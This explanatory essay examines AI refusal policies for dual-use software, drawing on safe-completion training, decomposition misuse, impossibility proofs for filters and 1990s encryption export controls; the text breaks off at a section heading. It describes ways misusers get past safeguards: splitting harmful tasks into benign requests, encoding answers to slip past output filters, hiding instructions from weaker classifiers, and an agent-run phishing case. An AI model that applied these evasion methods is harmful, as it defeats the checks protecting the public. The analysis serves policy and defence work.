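# Refusal policies and harm done through general-purpose software tools

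## How refusals work, and how ordinary tools come to do harm

A refusal policy is the set of written rules that determine which requests an AI model declines, together with the training and filters that apply them. Each large developer of language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, has one. A request for instructions to make a nerve agent is easy to judge, since very few people have a good reason to ask. Requests for software are harder to judge. People constantly ask models to write programs, and most of these are ordinary, such as a script that copies data between two systems or a scanner that looks for out-of-date machines on a network. The same program can serve a hospital or a gang of fraudsters, often without any change to the code. A policy that allows such programs will therefore sometimes help a criminal, but refusing to write them would turn away many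 honest people.

Governments faced a version of this problem long before language models existed, when they tried to control the export of software with both civilian and military uses. Their experience is the closest available evidence of how rules of this kind work in practice.

### From a written rule to a refusal

*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers usually set up refusals. The developer first writes a detailed policy, then trains the model to refuse malicious requests, or a second system to flag them, on examples that people write or that other models generate from the policy's text. Vague wording in the policy therefore tends to make the model behave erratically.

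OpenAI's published policy for model behaviour, the Model Spec, contains hard rules, which neither the businesses that build on the model nor their users can override, and defaults, which they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the document as a target, usually up to three months ahead of what current models do. The company gives several reasons for the gap. Training lags behind edits to the text and sometimes teaches behaviour that contradicts it. No training run covers every situation that arises in use, and a model that gives the right answers in training for the wrong reasons can behave wrongly in a new situation. The Model Spec is therefore good evidence of what OpenAI intends, but only testing can establish what a given model does.

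The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, including harm minimization. The rules on refusals seem to have changed less than the layout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the red lines unchanged and the ranking of instructions much as before.

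A language model that has only had its first training, in continuing text, has no settled habit of refusing. Developers add the habit in two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model sees requests paired with good answers and learns to imitate the answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes answers, a grader (usually another model) scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

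*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI carried out the first stage for o1 and o3, two models that reason in writing before they answer. Researchers put the relevant policy text next to a request and told a model to consult it. They recorded its reasoning and answer, and a second model, also given the policy, removed the examples with unsafe answers. They then trained on the remaining examples with the policy text removed from the requests, so the model learned to reason from the policy without being shown it.

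Until 2025 OpenAI trained its models either to comply fully or to refuse outright, depending on what the request implied about the person's intent. Yuan and colleagues show the weakness of this approach with two requests for the same information about a firing circuit for pyrotechnics. o3 answered the first in full because it read like an engineering exercise, but refused the second, which opened by asking how to light the material from a distance.

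OpenAI's replacement, safe-completion training, moves the judgement from the request to the answer. The model learns to choose between a direct answer, a general answer that leaves out operational detail, and a refusal that points to something useful. In the reinforcement stage each answer gets a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

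*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer with *s* = 0 scores 0 however useful it is. A curt refusal may be perfectly safe but score only, say, 0.2 because it barely helps the user. A safe overview that gets the user most of the way might score 0.7. Training therefore pushes the model to be as useful as it can within the rules. The old test was whether the user sought advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new test is whether the answer would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is allowed. If the user announces a plan to hurt someone, the model should still decline, even if the information alone would be allowed.

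Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic, with four answers to each. In a controlled comparison of two models that differed only in their safety training, the safe-completion model did better on ambiguous requests and about as well on plainly malicious ones. The developer was testing its own method, but the controlled comparison makes it hard to attribute the gain to a generally better model.

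It is less clear how much of this carries over to programs. Safe completion works largely by holding back detail, and an explanation of car theft can stay general, but a script that sends email either sends it or doesn't. Wording also still matters more than it should. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a test that presents the same task in harmless, ambiguous and malicious wordings, found that some models that looked safe on average still changed their behaviour under small paraphrases. Linder and colleagues gave three leading models two requests for the same actions on a company's cloud storage, with different opening lines. All three models refused one request and carried out the other.

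### What the model declines and what the service blocks

A user who meets a refusal often can't tell where it came from. The model may have declined, in which case it wrote the refusal and could have offered something else instead. Or a safety classifier, a separate, smaller AI system that reads requests or answers and can block them, may have stopped the exchange regardless of what the model would have done. *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes the same distinction between safeguards. Filtering the training data and training the finished model against misuse change the model, while monitoring and access control are part of the service through which people reach it.

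A model has only the conversation and any files or tools that come with it, while the service can also have the user's account, payment record and history of other sessions. OpenAI concedes that the model "rarely knows" a user's full situation or intent, what will happen to its output, or which other safeguards exist around it. A rule that depends on such knowledge is a poor one to train into a model, though it may be reasonable for the service.

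The split also determines which safeguards remain when someone downloads a model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (the numbers set during training) anyone can download and run. The download includes the model's trained refusals, which remain until someone removes them with further training, but not the developer's classifiers and monitoring.

OpenAI has rules for users as well as for the model. Under its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, a person who breaks or circumvents the rules may lose access. An example in the October 2025 Model Spec, since replaced, shows how the two sets of rules fit together. OpenAI (2025) told the model to refuse tips for getting away with shoplifting but to give a shopkeeper tips for deterring it, while admitting that a thief could use the second answer too. It classed that outcome as "human misuse rather than AI misbehavior" and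 left it to account enforcement.

Adding layers of safeguards helps, but they should not be expected to stop all harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also lists measures that operate after release, such as tools for detecting AI-generated content, and concludes that technical safeguards as a whole do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts.

### A program that sends email

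A general-purpose tool is software with many ordinary uses. It does no damage until the targeting step, when it receives the data, target or setting that makes it harmful. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, uses this to generate its tasks. The capabilities are neutral, and the same instructions become harmful once concrete values are filled in.

One example illustrates all the decisions a policy writer has to make. Suppose someone asks a model for a program that collects staff names and email addresses from company websites, removes duplicates and sends each person a message from a template. A recruiter could use it to approach engineers, a journalist could use it to reach people in an industry she is investigating, and a phishing crew could use it to pose as a trusted sender and trick people out of passwords or payments. Only the template's text and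 the choice of companies differ, and whoever runs the program can supply both long after the model has written it.

Written policy covers cases similar to this program but doesn't settle how a model should treat it. In the October 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told the model to comply when a user asks for estate agents in a Texas town with their contact details, because these businesses want customers to find them. In another example, a user wants to contact employees of a company, Acme, about a partnership, and asks for their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, social security numbers and credit card details. OpenAI wanted the model to decline to give the private data and suggest another way to approach the company. Both a flat refusal and an answer that set out to harvest names from social media and work out everyone's address counted as violations. In a third case, a user uploads an alumni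 directory and asks for the names and phone numbers in a spreadsheet. The model should comply, on the reasoning that the user already has the information.

The mailing program shares something with each example. Its addresses are published by choice, like those of the estate agents, and belong to employees, as at Acme. It also removes duplicates from a list, as in the alumni case. But the examples each concern one list, while the program can produce any number of lists for anyone who has a copy.

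### Split work and repurposed work

Decomposition misuse means reaching a harmful goal through pieces of work that each look harmless. It takes two forms.

In split work, a person has the harmful goal from the start and divides the task into harmless-looking requests. A phishing crew could get the mailing program this way without mentioning phishing. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), an early study of the idea, found that models could each be safe when tested alone but unsafe together. Its experiments paired a weak model with a frontier model, one of the most capable available. The weak model proposed harmless related tasks, the frontier model solved them, and the weak model used the solutions to attempt the original harmful task. In one set of results, every weak model did better with this help than alone, and better than the frontier models did when given the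 harmful task directly.

Repurposed work is a general-purpose tool that the person who requested it, or someone else, later puts to a harmful use. A recruiter has a model write the mailing program in March and uses it as he said he would. In September a former colleague takes a copy and sends fake invoices with it. Or the recruiter posts the code online, and a stranger finds it and misuses it. In either case, there was no harmful aim to detect when the recruiter made the request.

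Better questions, or a look at the requests side by side, may reveal the concealed purpose behind split work, but they can't reveal one behind repurposed work, because the person has no harmful purpose when making the request. A perfect lie detector would correctly clear the recruiter in March. To prevent the September fraud by refusal, a policy would have to refuse him in March anyway, along with everyone else who wants a similar program.

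Some cases fall between the two. A fraudster may hire a freelance programmer who knows nothing of the plan and asks a model for help. The fraudster already has a harmful aim when the freelancer makes the request, but this case is no easier for the model than repurposed work.

Research has concentrated on split work, probably because it is far easier to stage. An experimenter can divide a harmful task into pieces and count how often they get through. *Hidden in Plain Sight* does this with 253 tasks. Three classifiers that had played no part in creating the pieces judged each one without its context, to check that it looked harmless. No comparable experiment follows a harmless tool through months of ordinary use to see who ends up with it. Success rates from decomposition studies are therefore not estimates of how often honest work leads to harm.

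Neither form is a jailbreak, which makes a model do what it would recognise as forbidden, for instance by disguising the request or wrapping it in a fiction. When a jailbreak succeeds, the policy was right but the model failed to apply it, so the developer at least knows what to train against. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) notes that an attacker who splits up the work has no need to trick the model, because each request is benign. The model can apply the policy correctly every time and still contribute to the harm. Real attackers combine methods. Linder and colleagues cite both disguised intent and divided requests in connection with the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

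A developer also can't simply add the harmless pieces of a harmful task to the forbidden list. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that ordinary users ask for the same pieces, so blocking one may harm an honest user, while allowing it may give an attacker something they need.

### Export controls, and how far the comparison goes

Export controls require sellers to get the state's permission before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. During the Cold War, the Western allies coordinated their controls through a committee called COCOM, which aimed to keep weapons and sensitive technology from the Soviet bloc and China. *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (Ruohonen and Kimppa, 2019) traces how the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced COCOM, which dissolved in 1994. The arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use items, which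 are goods and technologies that are mainly commercial but could significantly enhance a military's capabilities.

Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on common control lists, which each member applies under its own law. The lists give technical descriptions of the goods, software and technology that need an export licence, which is the government's permission for a particular export or set of exports. Wassenaar has no equivalent of COCOM's formal reviews, at which one member could stop another's sale. Ruohonen and Kimppa counted Brazil, China and Israel among the important states that were still not members in 2019.

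In the United States the Commerce Department handles most dual-use items, under the Export Administration Regulations, and the State Department handles military ones. An American exporter with a piece of software has to work out what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Leaving the destination aside, a rule can turn on three things:

- **The item.** The software matches a description on the control list, whoever wants it and for whatever reason.
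- **The use.** The software may be on no list at all, but the exporter knows that the buyer wants it for a forbidden purpose, such as a missile programme. Lawyers call a rule of this sort a catch-all control.
- **The user.** The government has named the buyer as someone who may not receive the goods without a licence.

A refusal policy can use the same three kinds of rule, based on the item, the use or the user. An item rule covering the mailing program would have to describe software that reads web pages, tidies a list and sends mail, which would also describe much legitimate marketing software. A use rule would forbid phishing, which is the right target, but the model would have to find out what the program is for. A user rule would keep the program from known fraudsters, but only if the service knew who was asking.

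The comparison is useful because governments have spent decades trying to regulate software whose harm depends on how it is used, and their mistakes are public. They restricted the export of encryption, which protects both banks and spies, and fought over the restrictions through the 1990s. In 2013 the Wassenaar members added "intrusion software" to their control lists, after reports that repressive governments were using surveillance technology against their own people. When the Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in 2015, the computer security industry protested strongly. Ruohonen and Kimppa judge both texts vague and note that defenders often use offensive techniques too, as when a company hires testers to break into its own network. A policy writer today faces much the same drafting problem and has to deal with the same industry.

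Export licensing and model refusals differ in procedure. An exporter who applies for a licence gives its own name and the buyer's, describes the product and states the intended use, all in documents that officials can check. The officials can take weeks to decide, and they can consult other agencies or attach conditions. An applicant who makes a false statement risks legal penalties. A model receives a few lines of text from a person it usually cannot identify and answers within seconds. A user who lies to it risks losing their account but can often open another.

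Under export controls, the state writes the rules, and the exporter, which knows its product and often its customer, has to apply them. An AI developer, by contrast, writes its own refusal policy and builds both the model that applies it and the product that the policy restricts. The developer can revise a bad rule far faster than forty-odd governments can amend a common list, but it has no outside body to license doubtful cases.

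Export controls restrict what crosses borders and which states can receive it. An American company that sells listed software to a customer in Ohio generally needs no export licence, so even a badly drawn entry on the control list doesn't affect most domestic trade. Refusals apply to everyone, including both a recruiter in Ohio and a phishing crew abroad. A definition that is tolerable in an export rule, because it inconveniences a few thousand exporters, could therefore be far too broad for a model with hundreds of millions of users.

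## Decide what a refusal can be asked to guarantee

A policy writer needs to know what refusals could achieve if the model applied every rule perfectly. Developers can fix failures that come from vague drafting or weak training, but other failures would remain under any wording, so no refusal policy can guarantee to prevent them.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

In the best-known case against relying on the model, *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on facts outside the conversation, and that a misuser can leave those facts out. Their main example, a phishing email, is close to the mailing program. The email may mention an urgent deadline and ask the reader to click a link, as many honest emails do. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which is not in the model's input. They argue that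 a model would have to refuse to write any emails in order to refuse all phishing emails.

They find the same pattern elsewhere. A model might refuse to write anything false, but a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading framing afterwards. Most of a would-be bioterrorist's questions would concern general laboratory work, so a developer who wanted "to be sure" of giving no help would have to block bioengineering altogether.

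Refusals can't guarantee that a general-purpose tool won't be used for harm, because the model may lack the context to recognize misuse. But many misusers supply that context themselves. Someone who asks for an email that poses as a named bank's fraud department has told the model most of what it needs to know, and a refusal stops them at least until they think to ask differently.

The argument has also weakened since 2024 for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. An agent that runs a whole campaign has far more information than a model that writes one email. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a simulated case in which an agent drafts a phishing email, sends it, logs in with the passwords that come back and mails the stolen data to the attacker. Even if the first email looked harmless alone, the whole run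 leaves little doubt that it is an attack. The argument hasn't weakened in this way for the mailing program, because its user can run it without the model.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede some exceptions, including memorised copyrighted text and sexual images of children. A model should refuse to make sexual images of children because they are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They originally listed sexual images of adults made without consent too, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. A model can reliably avoid making such images only by refusing to make any intimate images, which they consider worthwhile, unlike refusing to write emails. A blanket refusal can therefore work without context, as long as people can do without the harmless uses it blocks.

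Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, accepts several of their points but rejects the general rule. He thinks some safety measures make sense in the model, and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. He argues that each case needs a careful choice between these levels, and that blanket statements excluding one of them don't help.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with O'Keefe less than their titles suggest. They don't call model training useless, and O'Keefe doesn't claim that it is enough. But Narayanan and Kapoor want defences against misuse to sit mainly outside models, at the points where attackers use the output, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. O'Keefe would not start with that presumption. The difference matters in less clear cases, where a refusal would stop some misusers but also turn away some honest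 users. Whether to refuse then depends on how many there are of each, which varies by harm.

More recently, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad portfolio of defences in which alignment, the work of making models behave as people intend, is only one part. They want resilience, which they call the most neglected part, to become central. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, and give this as a reason to look beyond aligning models and restricting their spread. This leaves room for O'Keefe's case-by-case choice, and the remaining disagreement is mostly about emphasis. *Position: Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026) also recommends layers of control, over the training data, the model and the deployed system. Its list of open problems includes two that ordinary software raises,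 which are that knowledge can have both good and bad uses and that models can combine things they learned separately.

### A harmful goal made of harmless requests

Pramod and colleagues define split work formally. Let *h* be a harmful goal and *q*₁ to *q*ₖ the requests that a user makes. The requests are a decomposition of *h* if

*q*₁, …, *q*ₖ together ⊨ *h*, but *q*ᵢ ⊭ *h* for every single *i*

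where ⊨ means "is enough to accomplish". In the examples they use, *k* runs from three to thirteen, with a median of seven.

Suppose a filter reads one request at a time and makes no mistakes, so it blocks a request exactly when that request alone is enough to accomplish something harmful. By the definition, it passes *q*₁ through *q*ₖ in turn, and the user then has *h*. Better training can't fix this, because the filter made no error. To stop *h*, it would have to block some *q*ᵢ that is harmless by itself, and because its only input is the text of *q*ᵢ, it would have to block that request for everyone.

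Suppose that 10,000 people a month ask for a program that collects published email addresses, and that 20 of them are preparing a phishing campaign. If all the requests read alike, a filter can only refuse everyone or no one. Refusing everyone stops the 20 misusers but also denies the program to 9,980 honest users. Real requests differ in wording, and a filter can use those differences, but a careful misuser can copy the way honest people ask.

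If a harmful goal can't be reached without a certain piece, the filter only has to block that piece. Where there are several such pieces, the policy can target the one that the fewest honest people need. For phishing, that is more likely to be the message posing as someone's bank than the code that sends it. But some harmful goals have no indispensable piece, and a misuser may be able to get a blocked piece elsewhere.

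In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) proves a matching result for systems assembled from several agents. Two agents can each pass a safety check alone, yet together reach a forbidden result that needs an ability from each. Spera acknowledges that the mathematics isn't new and that security researchers have studied such combinations for decades. In an accompanying analysis of 900 records of AI systems using several tools, 42.6% of the records included a step that needed two or more earlier results together. The records come from ordinary tasks, such as those in public benchmarks, so the figure doesn't estimate misuse, but it suggests that a rule against combining abilities would obstruct a great deal of normal work.

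### Why no filter can be complete

So far the filter has judged each single request correctly. Several proofs show that no filter can manage even that in every case.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. The theorem covers any property of what a program does, rather than how its text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has such a property. Acting as malware is one of these properties, so no filter can correctly sort all programs into permitted and forbidden by their behaviour.

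Rice's theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, and Glukhov and colleagues admit that it doesn't strictly cover real ones. Franco and Gershenson (2026) show in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* that when an agent's memory and running time are limited, a procedure can decide whether the agent will run a dangerous program, but the problem is PSPACE-complete. No known method for solving such problems stays practical as they grow.

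Both results concern the worst case, so a filter can still judge most everyday scripts correctly. It can also refuse any program that it can't analyse, though this will block some honest users. The main difficulty with general-purpose tools is predicting how people will use them, rather than how the tools will behave. Any competent programmer can see exactly what the mailing program does, but not whose addresses it will collect or what message it will send. Franco and Gershenson count a program as dangerous if it behaves identically to some dangerous program, whether or not anyone knows of that program, and their definition leaves out the data that the program runs on. The recruiter's copy and the phishing crew's copy behave identically, so this definition can't be used to tell them apart.

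A second proof by Glukhov and colleagues concerns filters that read only the model's answers. If a user can tell the model to rewrite its answer in a form that only the user knows how to reverse, any harmless-looking text might encode a forbidden answer. To stop every such answer, the filter would have to block everything. The proof assumes that the model follows these instructions accurately and that the filter can't see them. Glukhov and colleagues accept that it doesn't apply to a filter that also reads the request.

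Glukhov and colleagues also argue that a misuser who knows how the pieces of a harmful whole fit together can collect them in separate conversations. They use the alphabet to show the limit of this method. A model that will print single letters has in a sense supplied every forbidden text, but only to someone who already knows the text. Collecting pieces therefore helps a misuser only to the extent that the pieces contain something the misuser lacks. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and manage it with access controls and user monitoring.

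Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use cryptography to establish a different limit. Their main theorem concerns prompt filters that run much faster than the model they protect, as lightweight safety classifiers do. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until the reader has done a set amount of computation. In the classic version, the reader must square a number *t* times in sequence, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a large number *n*. The sender knows the factors of *n* and can take a shortcut. Ball and colleagues construct a model that solves such puzzles and follows the instructions hidden in them. A filter that runs for far fewer than *t* steps can't tell prompts containing these hidden instructions from innocent ones.

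Another of their theorems covers filters that read the model's answers, including filters with more computing power than the model. For any model, they construct a similar model and a standard of harm such that no efficient filter can tell the new model's harmful answers from the original's safe ones.

The theorems establish that such models exist, though Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may behave in a contrived way. The proofs don't estimate how many harmful prompts a real classifier misses, and they don't cover filters that can inspect the model's internal workings. They do give developers a reason to be cautious about guarding a strong model with a much weaker one, because the strong model may be able to interpret requests that the weak one can't.

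Ball and colleagues' conclusion that judgement has to be part of the model is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's seemingly opposite conclusion, because the two arguments concern different gaps in knowledge. The model can read a hidden instruction that the filter can't, so it helps to have the model do the judging. But neither the model nor the filter has seen the page behind a phishing link, so even a model with excellent judgement wouldn't know what is on it.

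Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, extends Gödel's incompleteness theorem, a 1931 result on the limits of formal proof, to show that no finite set of guardrails withstands every adversarial prompt. The proof concerns jailbreaks more than split or repurposed work, and it doesn't establish how hard a successful prompt is to find. In the 2026 announcement of the proof by NIST, the US standards institute where he works, Vassilev says defenders should aim to make finding new ways through take more resources than attackers have. He recommends constant testing, regular updates, and preparations to limit damage and recover quickly.

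### How much a series of answers gives away

A filter that sorts answers into forbidden and harmless ignores partial help. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, instead measure how much closer the answers bring a misuser to a forbidden conclusion. Suppose that someone wants the answer to a dangerous question, and gives the correct one a probability of *p* before using the model and *p*′ afterwards. Then

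leakage = *p*′ × log(*p*′ / *p*)

If a person's confidence in an answer rises from 10% to 90%, the leakage is 0.9 × ln 9, or about 2.0. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but the leakage is only about 0.02 because the person still hardly believes the answer.

Now suppose that a developer keeps the expected leakage from any single answer to at most ε. Glukhov and colleagues prove that the expected leakage from *k* answers is at most

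*k*ε + *D*

where *D* reflects how far the answers depend on one another. It is zero if, given what the misuser already believes, they are independent. To hold the total at a fixed level, the developer has to make ε smaller as *k* grows.

The paper's example of a defence that would do this returns the model's real answer with probability *t* and otherwise returns nothing, where *t* is ε divided by the most that any single question could leak. If that maximum is 0.5, *D* is zero, and the developer wants total leakage of at most 1 over 100 questions, then ε is 0.01 and *t* is 0.02. The model therefore answers one question in fifty, which makes it a fiftieth as useful to honest users.

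Glukhov and colleagues prove a looser limit for defences in general. A model can stay useful to people whose questions are far from the forbidden knowledge, but it may have to become less useful to people who need something close to it. For example, it could become much less useful to a vaccine researcher without becoming any less useful to a novelist.

This result is more useful to a policy writer than an impossibility proof because it quantifies the trade-off between safety and usefulness, but a developer can't directly apply it to software. It requires a list of forbidden questions with their answers, and an assumption about what misusers already believe. It also measures knowledge, while a phishing crew may already know how to write the mailing program and only want to save a week's work. The formula also assumes that the defence can't take earlier conversations into account, but a service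 with user accounts can.

### Work that turns harmful later

The results on split requests and leakage assume that the user already has a harmful goal. In Pramod and colleagues' definition, the user starts with that goal, *h*, and divides it up. When work is repurposed, the user has no harmful goal at the time of the request, so even knowing the recruiter's aims perfectly would give no reason to refuse him.

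The recruiter's case is harder because the recruiter leaves no traces of the goal for a service to look for, while someone who splits up a harmful task may leave some in other conversations or accounts.

A refusal would therefore need some ground other than the requester's aims. The obvious candidate is statistical, namely that programs of this kind fall into the wrong hands often enough, and then do enough damage, to outweigh their ordinary uses. If *m* is the chance that someone misuses a given copy, *H* the extra harm that would result and *B* the benefit of its honest use, the policy should refuse when

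*m* × *H* > *B*

No study gives a value for *m*, so a developer has to guess it. For the mailing program, *B* is substantial, and *H* is limited because many similar programs already exist. A refusal would therefore be hard to defend. For a program whose misuse could kill thousands of people, even a very small *m* might justify a refusal.

A rule on this basis is about the tool, and it applies to everyone who asks, including people the model has no reason to suspect. The written policy should state this. If the policy describes the refusal as a response to bad intent, a model trained on it may learn to treat honest people as suspects.

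### The goals a refusal policy can set itself

A refusal can serve several goals, which differ in what counts as success:

| Goal | The policy succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Prevention | nobody achieves the harmful result with the model's help |
| Delay | misusers need more time |
| Higher cost | misusers need more money, skill or effort, and some give up |
| Detection | the service finds misusers and can act against them |
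| Not taking part in harm | the model never knowingly helps |

The theory implies that refusals cannot guarantee that harm is prevented in general. Prevention is still a sensible aim where the output is itself the harm, as with sexual images of children, although by Vassilev's proof some prompt will get past the guardrails even there. A developer could come closer to guaranteeing prevention by allowing only a fixed list of approved requests and answers. Glukhov and colleagues note that the model would then work as a large lookup table, and that checking every combination of entries could require an unreasonable amount of resources.

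Refusals can still delay misuse. If each answer leaks at most ε and *D* is zero, the leakage formula implies that a misuser who needs a total of *T* must ask at least *T*/ε questions, or 100 if ε is 0.01 and *T* is 1. The delay is valuable if defenders can use it, for instance to repair a software flaw before attackers exploit it. But a misuser with many accounts can shorten the delay by asking the same number of questions in parallel.

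The proofs also don't rule out that refusals make misuse harder, since a way around them may exist but take too much effort to find. Refusals probably hinder careless and unskilled misusers most, because they state their purpose or give up after one attempt. Refusals do little against repurposed work, because the person who misuses the mailing program in September already has a copy and never interacts with the model.

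Narayanan and Kapoor argue that detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into the model. An analyst can take time to examine hundreds of queries from one account and use an actual attack as evidence of intent. A refusal can help by flagging the account for review, though it also shows the misuser which requests the model will refuse. When work is repurposed for harm, the first evidence usually appears outside the model developer's systems. The email provider that carries the fake invoices is better placed to notice them than the developer whose model wrote the program months earlier.

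Not taking part in harm is a goal for the model's own conduct, so the model can meet it without knowing the full context. It has to decline when the conversation reveals a harmful purpose, though a jailbreak can still make it fail. When it writes the recruiter's program, it has not knowingly helped anyone do harm, whatever happens in September. OpenAI took a similar view when it classed a thief's use of advice meant for shopkeepers as human misuse. However, a policy can meet this goal without reducing harm at all if the people who are refused get the same program elsewhere. The goal also depends on how much the model has to notice, because a model that overlooks obvious clues could meet it too easily.

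A refusal rule can be meant to keep the model from taking part in harm or to delay people who misuse it, and these goals need different tests. To test the first, a developer can give the model conversations that reveal a harmful purpose and count how often it helps. That count is of little use for testing delay, so the developer needs to measure how many more hours or questions a misuser needs when the rule is in force.

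## Check whether a refusal would deny anything

A refusal can delay misusers or make misuse harder only if the model would have given them something they can't easily get elsewhere. To check this with the availability test, the policy writer describes the output precisely, lists the other ways to get it, and estimates how much time, money, skill and risk each would involve. If the easiest alternative is about as easy as asking the model, a refusal denies misusers almost nothing, while honest users still lose the model's help.

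The test applies only when a request reveals no purpose and the only reason to refuse would be to keep the tool from people who would misuse it. The model should still decline an openly criminal request, even if similar code is free online.

A phishing crew that wants the mailing program has at least four alternatives to a guarded model (the costs are rough guesses):

| Alternative | What the crew gets | What it costs |
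|---|---|---|
| Free software | Separate tools that read web pages, tidy lists and send templated mail | An afternoon spent joining them together |
| Search | Tutorials and sample code for each step | A few days for a beginner |
| A hired programmer | The finished program | A modest fee, and a witness |
| An open-weight model | The finished program | A few minutes, once the model is running |

The request looks harmless, so the open-weight model would write the program, just as a guarded model would. The program is also simple enough that the crew wouldn't need a particularly good model. In the earlier example, 20 of the 10,000 monthly requests come from phishing crews. If 18 of those 20 would get the program elsewhere, a blanket refusal stops two campaigns and turns away 9,980 honest people.

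By contrast, refusing to write a working attack on a newly discovered browser flaw would deny the requester something, because no free tool exists yet, few programmers could write one, and most of those would refuse or charge a great deal. A policy writer has to apply the test to particular outputs because "security software" as a topic includes both those that a refusal would deny and those that it wouldn't.

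### Encryption on the munitions list

During the 1990s, the United States restricted encryption software, which people could increasingly get elsewhere. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an eavesdropper with no better method has to try them one at a time. A machine that tries a million keys a second would take about 13 days to try every 40-bit key and about 2,300 years to try every 56-bit key, though a thousand such machines could try every 56-bit key in a little over two years. One machine would take about 10²⁵ years to try every 128-bit key.

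The government at first had few rivals in cryptography. Until the 1970s, according to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), the most advanced techniques were secret and the commercial market was small. Businesses then began to send sensitive data between computers and wanted to protect it.

The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, a 2001 report for the US Congress, describes the rules these businesses faced. The government classed almost all encryption as a munition, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, advised on applications. Exporters could not ask a court to review the classification. The State Department did not have to consider whether foreign buyers could get a comparable product elsewhere. It generally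 allowed commercial exports with 40-bit keys, and it let some products with the 56-bit federal standard go to banks and to American companies' subsidiaries.

No law restricted encryption inside the United States, so many products came in two versions. A book from the technical publisher Packt says the domestic version usually had 128-bit keys and the international version was usually limited to 40-bit keys. The split was most visible after Netscape, an early browser company, invented a way to encrypt traffic between a browser and a website. Companies in Europe and Israel were free to sell strong encryption to Americans.

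In October 1996 the Clinton administration moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. The move could have helped exporters, because the law that Commerce normally applied took foreign availability into account, but the administration switched off those provisions for encryption. It also gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy. Manufacturers could export 56-bit products only if they agreed to develop, within two years, a key recovery system that lets a third party, and through it the police, get the key.

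The Congressional Research Service reports that officials thought the government should not help encryption spread, whatever was available abroad. They had considered the availability test and rejected it, and they didn't claim that foreigners had no other source of strong encryption.

### Source code in court

Several Americans challenged the rules as limits on free speech. Daniel Bernstein, a computer scientist, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program. He argued that requiring him to get a licence first was a prior restraint on speech. A federal court in California agreed, first about the State Department's rules and then about the Commerce Department's.

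In May 1999 an appeals panel upheld the decision by two votes to one. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse a licence. The dissenting judge replied that the overwhelming majority of people use such code to protect their communications, so exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech. In September the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion, and in January 2000 it sent the case back to the panel because the rules had changed. The next month the Commerce Department reportedly told Bernstein that he could post his code.

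Philip Karn's case came closer to the question of availability. The State Department let him export a book containing the source code of several encryption algorithms, but not a diskette with the same code. He argued that the algorithms were already widely available abroad. The court called this a dispute about foreign policy and declined to settle it. After Commerce also refused him a licence, the court ordered a hearing on whether the diskette differed materially from the printed code for someone who wanted a working encryption system. Asking this question is a good way to apply the availability test. The book and the diskette contained the same information, so the refusal denied a foreign buyer only the labour of typing in the code and correcting the mistakes.

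Peter Junger, a law professor who wanted to put encryption programs on his website, lost in the lower court but won on appeal in April 2000. The appeals court held that source code is protected speech, though it accepted that national security might justify regulating it. The government would have to show that the harms were real and that the rule "will in fact alleviate these harms in a direct and material way". The government would struggle to meet that standard with a licence requirement for something that every foreign buyer already has.

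### How the controls gave way

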